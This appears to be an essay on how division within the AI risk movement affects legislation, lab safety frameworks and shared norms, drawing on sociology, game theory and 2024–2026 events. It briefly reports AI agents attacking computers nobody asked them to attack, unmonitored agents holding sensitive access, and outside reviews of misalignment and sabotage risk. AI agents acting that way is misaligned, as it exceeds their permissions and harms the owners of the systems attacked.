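Duplicated work is probably the least harmful effect of division, since two lobbyists can visit twice as many offices as one. Contradictory requests may be the worst, because a legislator who would rather do nothing can quote one expert against another. Larger and smaller demands do not always conflict, since someone who wants a halt to AI development can still support a law on safety testing. They conflict when one side tells the legislator that the other side's proposal would do harm.

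Delay does more harm in AI than in most fields. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. If a movement takes a year to agree on a bill, the bill may cover last year's models.

### How bargaining grows with the number of groups

Suppose a joint position needs every group's consent, and each group has to settle its differences with each of the others. With n groups, n(n−1)/2 pairs have to settle their differences. Four groups make 6 pairs, ten make 45 and twenty make 190. If one of the twenty splits in two, 20 more pairs have to settle theirs.

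If every pair of groups has to reach its own agreement, twenty groups need 190 agreements. An umbrella body reduces that to 20 because each group deals only with the umbrella. Grouping the twenty into four camps of five reduces it to 46, with 10 agreements inside each camp and 6 between the camps.

The chance of unanimity falls quickly as the number of groups grows. If each of ten groups has a 90% chance of accepting a draft, and they decide independently, the chance that all ten accept it is about 35% (0.9 to the tenth power). With twenty groups, it is about 12%.

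These sums overstate the problem in that most pairs of groups have little to argue about, but they also leave out quarrels that can continue inside an umbrella body. Kretschmer's *Conflict and Factionalism in Peace Movements* describes one such quarrel in the Mobilization for Survival, a coalition that American anti-nuclear groups formed in 1977. The older peace groups wanted to concentrate on weapons, but local environmental groups, who also opposed nuclear power stations, became the majority and set the coalition's direction. An umbrella body with real authority is also a form of consolidation, which Sutton and Chaves suspect causes splits.

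The AI risk movement has no umbrella body of this kind. It has mostly used short public statements that people sign individually, such as the 2023 extinction statement and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter. Signatories have to agree only with the text, so little bargaining is needed, but the text has to be vague enough for all of them to accept.

### Do divided groups win less?

The best-known evidence that splits make protest groups less likely to succeed comes from the sociologist William Gamson, who studied a random sample of 53 American groups active between 1800 and 1945. *What Works?* (Fuller, 2005) reports that 49% of them won most or all of the new advantages they wanted, and that groups that suffered a schism were less likely to succeed. A later analysis by Frey and colleagues confirmed the pattern. This is probably because factions compete for the same resources and end up fighting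 each other more than they fight their opponents.

Giugni's *Was It Worth the Effort?* (1998) reviews several other reanalyses of Gamson's data. Steedly and Foley ranked not trying to displace the opponent as the most important factor associated with success, followed by the number of alliances and then the absence of factionalism. Jack Goldstone's reanalysis cast serious doubt on Gamson's findings and gave more weight to the political situation around a group. Frances Fox Piven and Richard Cloward rejected the emphasis on organisation and argued that poor people's movements do better when they avoid building strong organisations.

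Ghaziani and Kretschmer point out that Gamson measured internal conflict only by formal schism. His figures therefore cannot show whether a group that argues constantly but stays together does any worse than a harmonious one. Splits may also result from failure as well as cause it. Kretschmer cites a study of the British anti-nuclear movement in which the disagreements had existed from the beginning but became much more visible once the movement was in decline.

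The largest problem with applying Gamson's findings to the AI risk movement is that Gamson counted organisations, and the movement's camps are not factions of one organisation. Fuller concludes that schism harms a group and that a variety of groups helps a movement, though there is less systematic evidence for the second claim. In the civil rights movement, the NAACP fought court cases, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee brought in young people willing to take risks, and the Southern Christian Leadership Conference ran many of the central campaigns. Probably none of them could have done all this alone.

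In the 1980s, moderates and radicals both tried to control the American campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons. Moderates lobbied politely for small cuts in weapons spending, while radicals broke into secure sites, hammered on weapons and poured their own blood on them. Kretschmer reports that progress stalled as distrust grew. A variety of tactics seems more likely to help when each group can run its own campaign.

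Arguments about unity usually pay too little attention to Gamson's finding about displacement. Stop AI demands a permanent ban on AI as capable as humans, which would end the main business of the frontier labs. If Gamson's finding applies here, Stop AI would probably fail even in a fully united movement.

### When governments concede to divided movements

Research on separatists is less discouraging. Cunningham (2011), in *Divide and Conquer or Divide and Concede*, studied how states respond to self-determination movements, which seek autonomy or independence for a people. Divided movements received concessions at a much higher rate than united ones, and the more divided a movement was, the more likely it was to receive them. But concessions were more effective at settling the dispute when the movement was united.

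A state facing several factions does not know what the group as a whole would accept. Cunningham (2015) argues that a concession reduces this uncertainty and also strengthens the moderates. Suppose a government offers a minority the right to run its own schools. The moderate faction accepts and can show its followers a result. The hardliners refuse, so the government learns roughly how many people still want independence, and the dispute goes on.

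Division also makes a lasting bargain harder to reach. *Inside the Politics of Self-Determination* finds that more divided groups are more likely to win accommodation but also more likely to end up in civil war. *Actor Fragmentation and Civil War Bargaining* attributes the danger to division making it harder for each side to know what the other will accept and to trust the other to keep its promises. *Shirts Today, Skins Tomorrow* (Cunningham, Bakke and Seymour, 2012) examined a sample of groups from 1960 to 2008 and found that groups with more competing factions had more violence against the state and more fighting between factions.

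If legislators treat the AI risk movement in the same way, they will probably offer small measures that moderates want, and the argument will continue afterwards. The comparison is loose, however, because a separatist faction can threaten war, which puts far more pressure on a government than PauseAI can by phoning legislators. The main opponents of AI safety laws are also companies rather than the government, which both sides are trying to persuade. Counting concessions may also be misleading, because several minor ones can be worth less than one major one.

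### Two bills in California

| Episode | Support within the movement | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety-focused groups, pause advocates, many lab employees; Anthropic lukewarm | Safety plans, audits, a way to shut models down, liability | Veto |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Safety-focused groups, Anthropic | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Law |
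| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Safety-focused groups; early doubts at Anthropic | Safety plans, incident reports, limits on releasing dangerous models | Law, in a weaker form |
| Federal pre-emption, 2025 | All three camps | No federal ban on state AI laws | Defeated in the Senate, then partly revived by executive order |
| Pacing legislation, 2026 | Leaders of several labs; critics want more | Audits, resident evaluators, a speed limit | No law by early December 2026 |

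State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024, and the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued them over catastrophic harm. PauseAI supported the bill although it fell far short of a pause. More than 100 current and former employees of frontier labs also supported it.

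Only the lab-embedded camp was divided over the bill. OpenAI opposed it and said the subject belonged to the federal government. Anthropic asked for substantial changes in July, and legislators made many of them. In August Amodei wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain. Google, Meta, venture capitalists and several of California's Democratic members of Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed the bill. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

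An enthusiastic letter from Anthropic might have helped, but Newsom would probably have vetoed the bill anyway. He objected that it regulated models by their size and cost instead of by how people used them, and said it could give the public a false sense of security. Neither objection depended on disagreement among safety advocates. The changes Anthropic requested made the bill easier on the industry, yet most of the industry still opposed it.

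Exactly one year later Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, and it protects whistleblowers. This time Anthropic endorsed the bill. The two bills had similar supporters and went to the same governor, but only the one with firmer backing from a frontier lab became law, which looks like good evidence for unity.

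But the bills differed too much for a fair comparison. SB 53 has no compulsory audits, no shutdown requirement and no new liability for catastrophes. It also followed the advice of an expert group that Newsom had appointed after the veto, so it was close to his own policy. These differences made SB 53 easier for Newsom to sign and for Anthropic to support. The movement may have reached agreement by giving up stronger provisions, which a count of vetoes and signatures would not show.

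### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The bill required developers to have safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Safety-focused groups backed the bill. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the company had taken no official position, but worried that the bill was too broad and might hurt smaller firms. State senator Andrew Gounardes, one of the bill's sponsors, said this criticism was mistaken.

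Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it much closer to California's law. The maximum penalties fell to $1 million and $3 million. Anthropic and OpenAI welcomed the result.

Clark's remarks gave opponents a useful quotation, but there were stronger reasons for the changes. The technology industry had lobbied hard for months, and by December California had set rules that companies would have to follow from January anyway. A governor who wanted to sign a bill without a fight could copy them. The outcome resembles Cunningham's finding about concessions, because the moderates got a law and nobody thought the argument was over.

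### Pre-emption and the advantages of saying no

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. This was a form of pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. All three camps objected. Amodei argued against it in the *New York Times*, and pause advocates asked their supporters to call senators. The movement also had a lot of help from people who had never worried about extinction, including state attorneys general, Republican governors and child safety campaigners.

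The Senate removed the provision by 99 votes to 1 on 1 July. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the provision's main champion, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed. Still, the provision's opponents won, and they formed the broadest coalition that the AI risk movement has belonged to.

The coalition did not have to agree on much, since a child-safety campaigner and a researcher worried about superintelligence can both oppose a ban on state laws without agreeing on which laws the states should pass. But when allies draft a bill together, they can disagree about every clause. Division should therefore hurt a movement more when it is trying to pass a law than when it is trying to block one, though a single vote is only slight evidence for that.

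The victory did not last. Although Congress rejected another attempt later in the year, President Trump signed an executive order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. The camps could not have stopped him from signing it even if they had agreed with each other.

By late 2026 the camps still agreed on how far a federal law should override state law. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that a federal law should mostly set a minimum and leave states free to go further, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate, strongly agrees with both points.

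### Rival political spending

In August 2025 a network of super PACs called Leading the Future launched with more than $100 million to support candidates who favoured the AI industry's agenda and oppose those who didn't. According to Transformer, its backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the AI company Perplexity and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly and was running for Congress.

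The other side organised later and with less money. Two former members of Congress, a Republican and a Democrat, set up a network called Public First to support candidates who wanted AI safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to the network's advocacy group. That was at most a fifth of Leading the Future's initial funding, but more than 30 times what PauseAI had spent in total since 2023.

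Investors and technology companies could have outspent the AI risk movement even if all its groups had pooled their money, so division does not explain the gap in spending between the two sides. The companies and investors also had a commercial reason to spend, whether or not PauseAI and Anthropic were on good terms. Some of the movement's separation is useful. American charities may not support or oppose candidates, so a movement that wants to influence elections needs separate organisations to do it.

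Division has more plausibly hurt the movement by affecting where its money comes from. One of the largest gifts on the safety side came from Anthropic, which the proposed laws would regulate and which pause advocates do not trust. Opponents can say that the company is buying rules that suit it. If donors had trusted the movement's campaigners more, the movement might have depended less on a frontier lab.

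### Amodei's pacing proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called in September for AI companies to slow down, because AI had begun to speed up the building of better AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had that summer attacked computers that nobody had asked them to attack. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could be able to take over the entire internet.

His plan had three steps. First, each frontier lab would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic committed to on its own. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Some of this would need the government's help because it is "legally challenging", presumably under antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with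 authoritarian ones.

Amodei distinguished pacing from a pause. He wrote that the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. Studying them would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Pause advocates can reply that a movement needs years to win a law, so it has to start asking before the law is needed.

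*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reported that Sam Altman and Elon Musk both responded favourably. Karpf objected to letting the industry regulate itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) said the industry's warnings had met "political intransigence" in Washington, where neither Trump nor Congress was in a hurry to act. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI leaders were becoming a serious political liability.

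Even so, the White House published an accord on superintelligence that, by Amodei's account, advocated steps similar to his proposal for resident evaluators. It also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. The hotline came out of a state visit in the same month as his essay, so diplomats had probably been discussing it before he published.

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) outlined legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, resident evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and pacing in general. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", since it might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first and would delay its benefits. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all asked for strict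 limits on the same day. Under Amodei's version, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help develop the next one. David Sacks called the plan regulatory capture, an attempt by established companies to obtain rules that would protect them from competitors.

People who want a halt thought the plan too weak. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, had already compared the September proposal to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. When Anthropic offered a voluntary wait of 14 days, he raised the slower speed to 85. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, was friendlier and called the plan a step in the right direction. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than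 America's lead over China. It wants a pause as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal.

These reactions include one real contradiction and a good deal of agreement. Amodei tells legislators that a pause would be a mistake, while Lifland tells them it is the best course. But neither Häggström nor Lifland argues that Congress should reject audits or a 60-day wait. A legislator who wanted to pass Amodei's five principles would have support from several lab leaders and would face criticism mainly from people who wanted more.

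Sacks would almost certainly have made his accusation anyway. In October 2025, almost a year before the first pacing essay, he had already accused Anthropic of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Division may have made the accusation more believable, since Karpf and some pause advocates also distrust a company that asks for rules while leading the race. Only a few days have passed since the November essay, so its effect on legislation is unknown.

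### What elections and industry would have done anyway

These episodes suggest that agreement within the movement mattered less than who held office and how hard companies fought. Trump's victory in 2024 ended Biden's executive order on AI, and the disputes between the camps could not have changed whether it survived. The movement was about as united against pre-emption in December 2025 as in July, but it won in July, when the decision was up to senators who also heard from their own governors, and lost in December, when it was up to Trump.

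Congress's failure to act in the autumn of 2026 is harder to blame on division, because the leaders of rival labs were then closer to each other, and to their critics, than at any time since the extinction statement of 2023. Years of contradictory advice may already have used up the movement's credibility. Curi's report is consistent with that explanation, but politicians may equally have tired of hearing billionaires predict disaster from a product they were selling.

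Division probably had more effect on what the laws contained than on whether they passed. Anthropic's hesitation over SB 1047 contributed to a softer bill, and the laws that followed in both states rely heavily on disclosure. But the industry was also pushing for softer laws, with more money, so even this effect is uncertain. Testing it would require comparing similar bills in different states, some with the camps united and some with them divided, and there have been too few such bills so far.

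### Insiders, outsiders and the broad coalition

Some people in the movement think division is an advantage. Insiders can draft workable rules and talk to officials who would never meet a protester, while outsiders can make those officials feel that doing nothing is risky. In animal welfare campaigns, some groups have for years negotiated with food companies while others exposed what happens on farms. Experiments on public opinion give only weak support to the idea that radicals make moderates more popular, but legislators may respond to pressure even from people the public dislikes.

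Transformer describes two cases that campaigners find encouraging. Insulate Britain blocked major roads and was unpopular, and the group said its direct action had failed. Social Change Lab nevertheless credits it with bringing home insulation to public attention, after which more moderate groups won policy changes. Joseph Miller of PauseAI UK prefers the example of the British campaign against the slave trade, which combined lobbying in Parliament with growing popular support. That campaign took twenty years, from the founding of its committee in 1787 to the Act of 1807, which is too long for people who expect dangerous AI within a few years.

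Cathy Rogers, who co-wrote Social Change Lab's report on AI, says a movement can tolerate many tactics only if its members share an overall goal. Members of the climate movement agree on slowing and reversing warming, but the AI camps have no shared goal because they disagree about whether anyone should build powerful AI at all.

Anton Leicht objects that a mass movement would muddy the policy debate, a concern about breadth more than division. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who now works on AI evaluation, gives the example of data centres' water use, where safety researchers and other critics of AI can hardly agree on the facts. If a coalition has to campaign on every member's grievance, a legislator may hear so many requests that the one about catastrophic risk is overlooked. On this view, the movement should accept having fewer supporters in order to stay apart from unsuitable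 allies.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026) thinks this caution is misplaced. She argues that too much regulation would do only a tiny fraction of the harm of too little, and that a badly designed rule will often just slow AI down, which she would welcome. She also doubts that involving the public is very dangerous. Her argument is strong for someone who already thinks the risk of catastrophe is high, but it does not quite answer Leicht's worry that a clumsy campaign will produce no useful rule at all. The defeat of pre-emption is some evidence against Leicht, because a very mixed coalition kept to one clear demand, though that demand was easy to keep to.

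A division of labour breaks down when one group's work damages another's. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, accuses some pause advocates of this. He supports working for a global pause, but if that fails, he wants the more careful companies to use whatever lead they have to research how to make AI safe. He argues that campaigners who press those companies to stop on their own, and their staff to resign, would sacrifice this fallback while doing little or nothing to make a global pause more likely.

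Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, replies that Alexander attacked the weakest version of the idea. A company could stop training new models, move its researchers to safety work and products, and resume training if nobody followed. It would lose some of its lead, but most of the fallback would remain. Alexander would presumably prefer a promise to pause if others do, but Irving argues that such promises are not clearly easier to get, since a company would have to act on ambiguous evidence of what its rivals were doing.

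## What division does to shared safety norms

Irving notes, in discussing promises to pause, that it is hard to know what rivals are doing. This difficulty also affects the movement's safety norms. People follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and to object to breaches, so it doesn't need a court to enforce it, but it can collapse quickly once people stop expecting others to comply.

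### The assurance game

In an assurance game, each player prefers to cooperate if enough others do, and prefers not to otherwise. Suppose five labs each choose between caution and speed. A fast lab gets a benefit of 6 whatever the others do. A cautious lab gets 10 if at least three of the other four are cautious too, because the whole field is then safer. Otherwise it gets 2, because it falls behind and the danger remains.

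If all five labs are cautious, each gets a payoff of 10, and any lab that sped up alone would drop to 6. If all five are fast, each gets 6, and any lab that slowed down alone would drop to 2. Both situations are therefore stable, and the labs can get stuck in the second even though they all prefer the first.

A lab's choice therefore depends on its confidence in the others. If p is the chance that at least three of the other four are cautious, caution is worth 10p + 2(1 − p) on average, which exceeds 6 only if p is above one half. The table assumes that each competitor decides independently. Its last column adds a sixth lab, so caution succeeds only if at least four of the other five are cautious.

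| Chance that each competitor is cautious | Average benefit of caution, five labs | Average benefit of caution, six labs |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8.6 | 7.9 |
| 65% | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 5.8 | 4.7 |

A lab that prefers caution and thinks each competitor is 60% likely to be cautious still does better by racing. If it puts that chance at 65%, it would be cautious among five labs but not among six, even though it trusts the sixth as much as the others. A split that leads to a new lab can therefore end caution just by adding a competitor, and it does more damage if it also lowers trust.

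The real labs may be in a worse position than this. If a lone fast lab among cautious ones got 12 instead of 6, every lab would race even if it fully trusted the others. That would be a prisoner's dilemma, which takes penalties to solve, not just reassurance. Several lab leaders' calls for pacing suggest an assurance game, but only weakly, because a lab in a prisoner's dilemma would also want its competitors to slow down.

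### Conditional pledges

A conditional pledge removes much of the risk of going first. Suppose each of the five labs can sign a promise to be cautious that binds only if at least three others sign. If enough labs sign and keep their word, each signatory gets 10. If too few sign, they all get 6. A lab can therefore sign without first being confident that the others will. Tegmark used this device on a small scale in 2025. He invited company employees who feared a backlash to tell him they would sign his statement if five or ten colleagues did.

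A petition like Tegmark's needs only a trusted person to keep count, because anyone can see a signature. A pledge between labs also needs monitoring, because outsiders mostly can't see how cautious a lab is being. A split can damage both trust and monitoring. Tegmark had just described two opposing camps and was campaigning for one of them, which may have made people in the other camp reluctant to give him their names. When researchers leave to found a rival company, they and their former colleagues can no longer see each other's work.

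### Nonviolence and obedience to the law

Among the protest groups, the norm against violence has held, but the norm of obeying the law has weakened outside PauseAI. People who join a PauseAI protest accept a code of conduct. They promise to avoid physical and verbal aggression, comply with local, regional and national laws, and report anyone they see breaking the code. After a threat locked down OpenAI's offices in November 2025, as WIRED reported, PauseAI US said its volunteers must sign a similar agreement to remain nonviolent and follow the law.

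Stop AI, whose founders had fallen out with PauseAI over illegal protest, kept the rule against violence but rejected the rule against breaking the law. It enforced the rule against violence firmly, as its expulsion of Kirchner showed. Violence would have discredited either group, so both had good reason to oppose it whether or not they were on good terms.

PauseAI lost some control in the split. PauseAI US says its joint protest with Kirchner in February 2024 followed its own high standards. Once he had his own organisation, PauseAI US could only tell the public that the two groups were separate. PauseAI probably became more law-abiding because the people who wanted to break the law had left, while the movement as a whole became less so.

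PauseAI and PauseAI US both still treat nonviolence as binding, but their quarrel over Elmore was partly about whether an insult violates it. PauseAI, the international body, forbids derogatory remarks in its code, while the 2025 statement by PauseAI US was about violence, threats and breaking the law.

### Published safety frameworks

In a safety framework, a company describes which abilities would make its models dangerous and what it will do about them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. For example, a model that could help someone make biological weapons would need stricter safeguards. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up.

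Anthropic (2026) says in its explanation of the policy's third version that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months, and that California, New York and the EU have since started to require them.

Anthropic has weakened its promise to stop. In October 2024 it replaced pre-specified tests with a general argument that its models were far enough from the danger thresholds. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its current security standard had to withstand. In February 2026 it dropped the commitment to pause. According to Semafor, an executive told *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

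Anthropic also gave other reasons. It had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would persuade other companies and governments to act, but its tests could not show clearly when a model had crossed one. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but even a long laboratory trial did not show that the risk was high. It might also eventually need some security that no company could achieve alone. These points are reasonable, but they show how much the original promise depended on others following.

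Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also contains conditional pledges, two of which could delay a highly capable model:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
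- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will wait until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither pledge applies in a close race where one competitor is careless or secretive, which is probably the most likely case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but it does not promise to. It also admits it will often lack the information to tell which scenario it is in.

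Other companies can copy a weaker safety promise as easily as a strong one. OpenAI's framework has said since April 2025 that it may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. thezvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered every lab's safety commitments worthless. If these observers are right, fewer companies will make such promises and fewer people will believe them.

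Anthropic has replaced part of the old commitment with disclosure. It now publishes regular risk reports, and since April 2026 the trust that helps govern the company can require an outside review of them. The August report was frank enough to disclose a case of unmonitored agents with access to sensitive resources, one of the worrying items thezvi discusses in *Anthropic Risk Report*. But in July Anthropic reduced the guaranteed readership of the fully unredacted reports from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 employees.

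### Outside scrutiny

Outside scrutiny of the labs has spread since 2025, although it remains voluntary. In early summer that year, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models. eWeek's *OpenAI and Anthropic Stress-Tested Each Other's AI* reports that OpenAI examined Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, while Anthropic examined four OpenAI models. The labs looked for bad tendencies and did not try to assess the threats fully. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), none of the models seemed seriously misaligned, but three of OpenAI's were more willing than its o3 model to help with misuse, such as making drugs.

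This exchange took place less than five years after Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, so a split evidently does not rule out later cooperation. But the arrangement was fragile because each company depended on a competitor for access. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* says Anthropic withdrew the special access shortly afterwards because of a dispute over terms of use.

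An evaluator that sells no rival model avoids that problem. The best known is METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models. It reviewed an early risk report, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in a pilot assessment for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which examined the risks from AI agents used inside the companies.

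In October 2026 METR reviewed what Anthropic's August report said about misaligned models. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only the company's internal version of the report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Anthropic could have redacted their critical review or vetoed its publication, but did neither. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

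Anthropic had just agreed to better terms for later reviews. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced that a METR team was getting access similar to an employee's. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team had six members and that Anthropic could not veto their conclusions.

Anthropic invited outside scrutiny, but commercial rivalry limited it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers could not check much of the reasoning. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the risk had been low but thought Anthropic's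 models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argued in September that it is not, because METR has too few staff, Anthropic can revoke its authority at any time, and the two organisations are too close. METR says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Anthropic's policy bars reviewers with family, romantic or household ties to its staff, but not reviewers who are friends with them.

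Gyges is right about authority, because METR can criticise a model but cannot stop Anthropic from training or releasing it. "No" still seems too strong, because METR has since published conclusions that Anthropic is unlikely to have welcomed. The movement's small social circle probably made it easier for METR to gain access to the company, but it also gives outsiders a reason to doubt what METR finds there.

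Scrutiny also has some official support now. In September 2026 six AI companies signed the White House accord on superintelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of it as "police yourselves". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

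### Whether to work at a frontier lab

The movement has never had a shared norm about whether people who fear AI should work for the companies building it, and the quarrel over this has become harsher. Much of the safety-focused camp sees a technical safety job at a lab as respectable and often prestigious, while many pause advocates, including Elmore, consider such a job wrong.

In his November essay, Amodei recalls the "haunting question of whether to work in the field at all". He concluded that the danger depended on how carefully companies trained, tested and restrained their models, and that cautious people could therefore reduce it by building AI themselves.

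Critics reply that this underestimates how much working at a lab changes people. New employees come to like their colleagues, may receive valuable shares, and may talk each other into compromises they would once have rejected. Pause advocates also complain that effective altruists worry too much about staying on good terms with the companies. Part of the disagreement is about feasibility, as with Plan 1 and Plan 2, but that explanation won't satisfy people who think the work itself is wrong.

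A possible compromise is to work only for labs that meet certain standards, which Amodei says can put pressure on the others. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Candidates have this influence only if they would work for some labs but not others, because a company gains nothing by trying to attract someone who would work anywhere or someone who would never work at a lab. The compromise also needs some agreement about which standards are good enough, which the two sides are unlikely to reach while one regards every lab job as a betrayal.

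A strict rule against associating with lab staff would also make outside scrutiny harder. METR's evaluators have to work beside Anthropic's employees every day, and they need enough goodwill to get honest answers.

### Do breakaway labs spread caution or speed?

Amodei uses the term "race to the top" for the process by which one company's good practices lead its competitors to raise their standards. If it works, the split that created Anthropic may have made OpenAI and Google DeepMind safer too. The best evidence for this is the quick spread of safety frameworks. But the claim that Anthropic caused that spread comes from Anthropic, and the British government had also asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. OpenAI's framework followed that December and Google DeepMind's in May 2024, and both companies might have written one without Anthropic's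 example.

The opposing claim is that Anthropic made everyone hurry by giving the industry another strong competitor. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that a company can do more to raise others' standards when it is in the lead, but that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. Anthropic argues in its policy that if a careful developer paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Every lab that considers itself careful can use that argument to keep going.

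Anthropic's defenders can give the lab-embedded camp's usual answer that other labs would have raced without Anthropic, as OpenAI did in 2022. An extra competitor probably matters less in a field that already has several, but the assurance game shows that it can still be decisive when the labs barely trust each other.

The practices that spread were mostly easy for companies to adopt, such as publishing a framework, filtering requests about biological weapons or cooperating with an evaluator. The promise to stop training, which could have made a company lose its lead, was dropped. So both claims are probably true of different practices. Breakaway labs seem able to spread precautions that demand little of a company, but they make it harder for anyone to slow down. Nobody knows which effect is larger, because nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done if Amodei and his colleagues had stayed.

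### Separating division from commercial pressure

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI, which is now one of Anthropic's main commercial rivals, so it is hard to tell whether old distrust or present competition weakened a given norm. Anthropic partly blamed "heightened competition" when it dropped its pause commitment, according to Firstpost, and Karpf blames the race for market share and investors' money. But a company has an obvious interest in blaming its competitors, so its statements alone can't establish the cause.

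The best test would compare competitors that came from a split with equally strong ones that did not. If OpenAI relaxed its rules as readily after a release by Google as after one by Anthropic, the history between OpenAI and Anthropic would not matter much. A second test could use Anthropic's changelog, which lists nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. A researcher could code each change as stricter or looser and check whether the looser ones tended to follow competitors' releases or internal quarrels and resignations. One company's revisions would be too few for a firm answer, so the study would need every lab's framework, and preferably the internal documents in which managers discussed the changes.

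The protest groups are the closest comparison for now because they have no product to sell, though they do compete for donations. PauseAI has split twice since 2024, and all the resulting groups still reject violence. This suggests that division alone doesn't necessarily destroy a norm that each group has an interest in following.

A law could provide a cleaner test of whether commercial pressure or distrust keeps labs from restoring their stricter safety promises. Amodei proposes making every lab wait before using a new model to build the next one. Caution would then set each lab back less relative to the others, but the camps would be as divided as before. If the labs then restored their stricter promises, commercial pressure was probably the main obstacle. If they still refused because they expected each other to cheat, distrust was also to blame, and they would need better monitoring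 as well as a common rule.

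## Forecasting the next split: a worked example

A donor choosing between two protest groups, or a government relying on a lab's safety promises, would like to know which organisation will split next. Nobody can predict this with much confidence, but the church records and the AI risk movement's few known cases are enough for a rough estimate. Working through the estimate shows how much it depends on judgement.

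### Three events that need separate forecasts

People who predict that "the movement will split" may mean any of three events. A faction may leave an organisation, as Anthropic's founders left OpenAI. An alliance between camps may end while every organisation in it stays intact. Or individuals may leave without founding a rival.

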